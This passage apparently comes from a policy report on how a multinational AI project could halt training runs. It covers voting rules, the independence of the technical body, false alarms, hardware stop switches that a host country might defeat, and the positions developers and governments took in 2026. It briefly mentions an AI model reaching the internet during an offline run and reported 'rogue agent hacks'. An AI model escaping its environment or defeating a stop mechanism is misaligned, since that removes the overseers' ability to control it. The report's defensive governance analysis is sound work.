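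A restart condition like this is attractive because it depends on whether the problem is fixed. However, OpenAI set its own condition and judged whether it had met it. In a joint project someone else would have to judge, so the condition works best as an addition to one of the other rules. For example, every halt could come with a list of tests that would end it if passed, and still expire after 30 days unless the technical body renewed it.

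Expiry looks like the better choice for a first agreement, because a government is more likely to accept a rule that stops its work for a month at a time than one that lets four others stop it indefinitely. Anthropic is already trying a simpler rule of this type. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that the company must wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. The wait starts without anyone having to find a danger, and it ends on a fixed date.

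### Getting the technical body to act

A government that opposes a halt has the most influence before the technical body recommends one, because blocking it afterwards takes seven votes. Governments would therefore probably lobby earlier, while engineers are still deciding what they have found, and outsiders would find this lobbying harder to see.

The charter could list the findings that require a halt, such as a model reaching the internet during an offline run. The EU's deficit fines suggest this would only partly work. In 2016 the Commission made the required recommendations but set the fines at zero. A technical body under pressure could similarly limit a halt to one hour or one small part of a run, so the charter would also have to fix the halt's length and scope. Whether engineers would then resist a powerful host is conjecture.

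The technical body may also hold back without anyone pressuring it, as governments have done with chemical weapons inspections. Perez describes a simpler case from a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026. A man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes while passengers walked by without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator, and no voting rule prevented them from doing so.

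The Single Resolution Board decided against resolution in most of its cases, so the record only weakly supports relying on a technical body instead of governments. A better answer comes from import duties, which usually start with a complaint from industry. A joint project could similarly let any engineer demand a written answer from the technical body within a few hours. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI already lets any employee nominate an incident for public disclosure, and a safety committee settles disagreements. We can only guess whether engineers on loan from ten governments would use such a right, particularly against their own.

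The project could also copy OpenAI's August procedure, so that an alert stops the run unless the technical body clears the alert within 30 minutes. Nobody would then need the courage to order a halt, though someone could still clear alerts too easily.

### Appointments to the technical body

A member that can't win the vote on a halt might try to disable the technical body instead, as happened to the WTO's Appellate Body and the UN panel of experts on Iran. Letting officials stay until their successors arrive and setting the budget several years ahead might prevent this, but that is conjecture, because neither of those bodies had such safeguards.

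Capture is a different danger, and the cases provide much less evidence about it. The United States and Russia left seats empty and did not need to fill them with allies. In a joint project, the host might prefer a friendly technical body to an empty one. Inverting the vote on appointments would make this easier, because if it takes seven objections to block a nominee, four members can secure the appointment by not objecting. Whoever chose the nominees would then effectively control appointments. Scientific academies in several countries could make the nominations, but that is again conjecture.

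### The cost of false alarms

At seven votes, a false alarm delays the project by about 12 days on average under the assumptions above. If nine in ten alarms are false, the project loses about 112 days to false alarms for every true one, which is more than governments would tolerate for long.

Better evidence would help more than a different threshold. If members recognised false alarms more reliably, each backing one with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average loss would drop to just over three days. The project would then lose about 30 days per true alarm, and fewer if the technical body admitted its mistakes promptly. These figures rest on invented probabilities, because nobody knows how often a technical body would be wrong.

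Developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that they can survive pauses of this length. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, before its 11-day pause in September. Anthropic also paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) and later postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But these companies chose when to stop and resume, and OpenAI still says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A developer would presumably object much more if its rivals could impose the delay.

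Banco Popular's investors could not get their bank back, whereas a project that saves the model can usually resume training later and lose only time. An immediate halt is therefore easier to justify for training than it was for banks. It is harder to justify for deployed models, since hospitals or companies may depend on them. Perez makes the same point about escalators, where pressing the stop button without good reason can injure riders. A charter could require deployed models to be shut down in stages, though this would be slower.

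### A host that ignores the order

The existing cases are discouraging here. Russia and China treat the restored UN sanctions on Iran as void, and the United States has still not implemented a WTO copyright ruling from 2000.

The most promising reply is to build the halt into the machines. OpenAI's stopping system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. If the system fails, model output stops too. A joint project could require that its computers run the model only while they keep receiving permission from servers in several member countries, so that cutting the connection would also stop the model.

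This is conjecture, because a host might have a reason to defeat the switch, while OpenAI has no reason to defeat its own. The host would control the building and could have months to study the equipment. OpenAI's system also stops a model from producing output, which would interrupt reinforcement learning but might not interrupt the earlier stage in which a model learns from stored text. To halt that stage, the project would need some control over the chips themselves.

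The members could also spread the computers over several countries, so that no host had enough to finish a large run alone. This would probably make training slower and more expensive. It would also let each host stop the project by switching off its share. This arrangement is also untested, but it avoids relying on the good faith of a single government.

### Who would accept a binding halt now

No major government or leading developer is known to have agreed that an outside international body may halt its AI work. The statements of autumn 2026 show much more support for slowing AI work down than for giving outsiders the power to halt it.

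The shift among developers began in September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival powers by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Letting outsiders halt a run would probably be at least as hard as the speed limit.

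*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days. But Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips, so we can infer little from the criticism about how Beijing would view a halt rule that bound both sides equally. The two governments have since taken a smaller step. In a later essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either side could use a hotline to warn the other, but it would give neither any power over the other's training runs.

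At home, the US government has preferred voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it did, the accord would still be a national law, and American officials would decide how to use it.

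OpenAI has gone somewhat further, promising to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Around the end of November it also proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability limits. It did not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check, so it is impossible to tell whether an outside body could ever say no.

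In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted laws to slow it down, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model for recursive self-improvement. On 6 December he added that he would support a pause if it were truly global and verifiable, but considered this very unlikely. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) specifies that China would have to take part. Amodei also doubted that such an agreement would last, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

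In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks this order is wrong. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. The disagreement is mainly about whether a pause by one side would make the other more willing to agree, and no one has tried such a pause.

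Britain is the government most likely to raise the question with others. 杨 reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a global system for AI safety and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement. Amodei supports the effort.

Most of these statements concern a pause in the whole field. The ten-member design is much narrower and would stop one run in one project, usually for days or weeks, after a specific finding. Developers already accept such halts when their own staff order them. It is still unclear whether they and their host governments would let someone else give the order.
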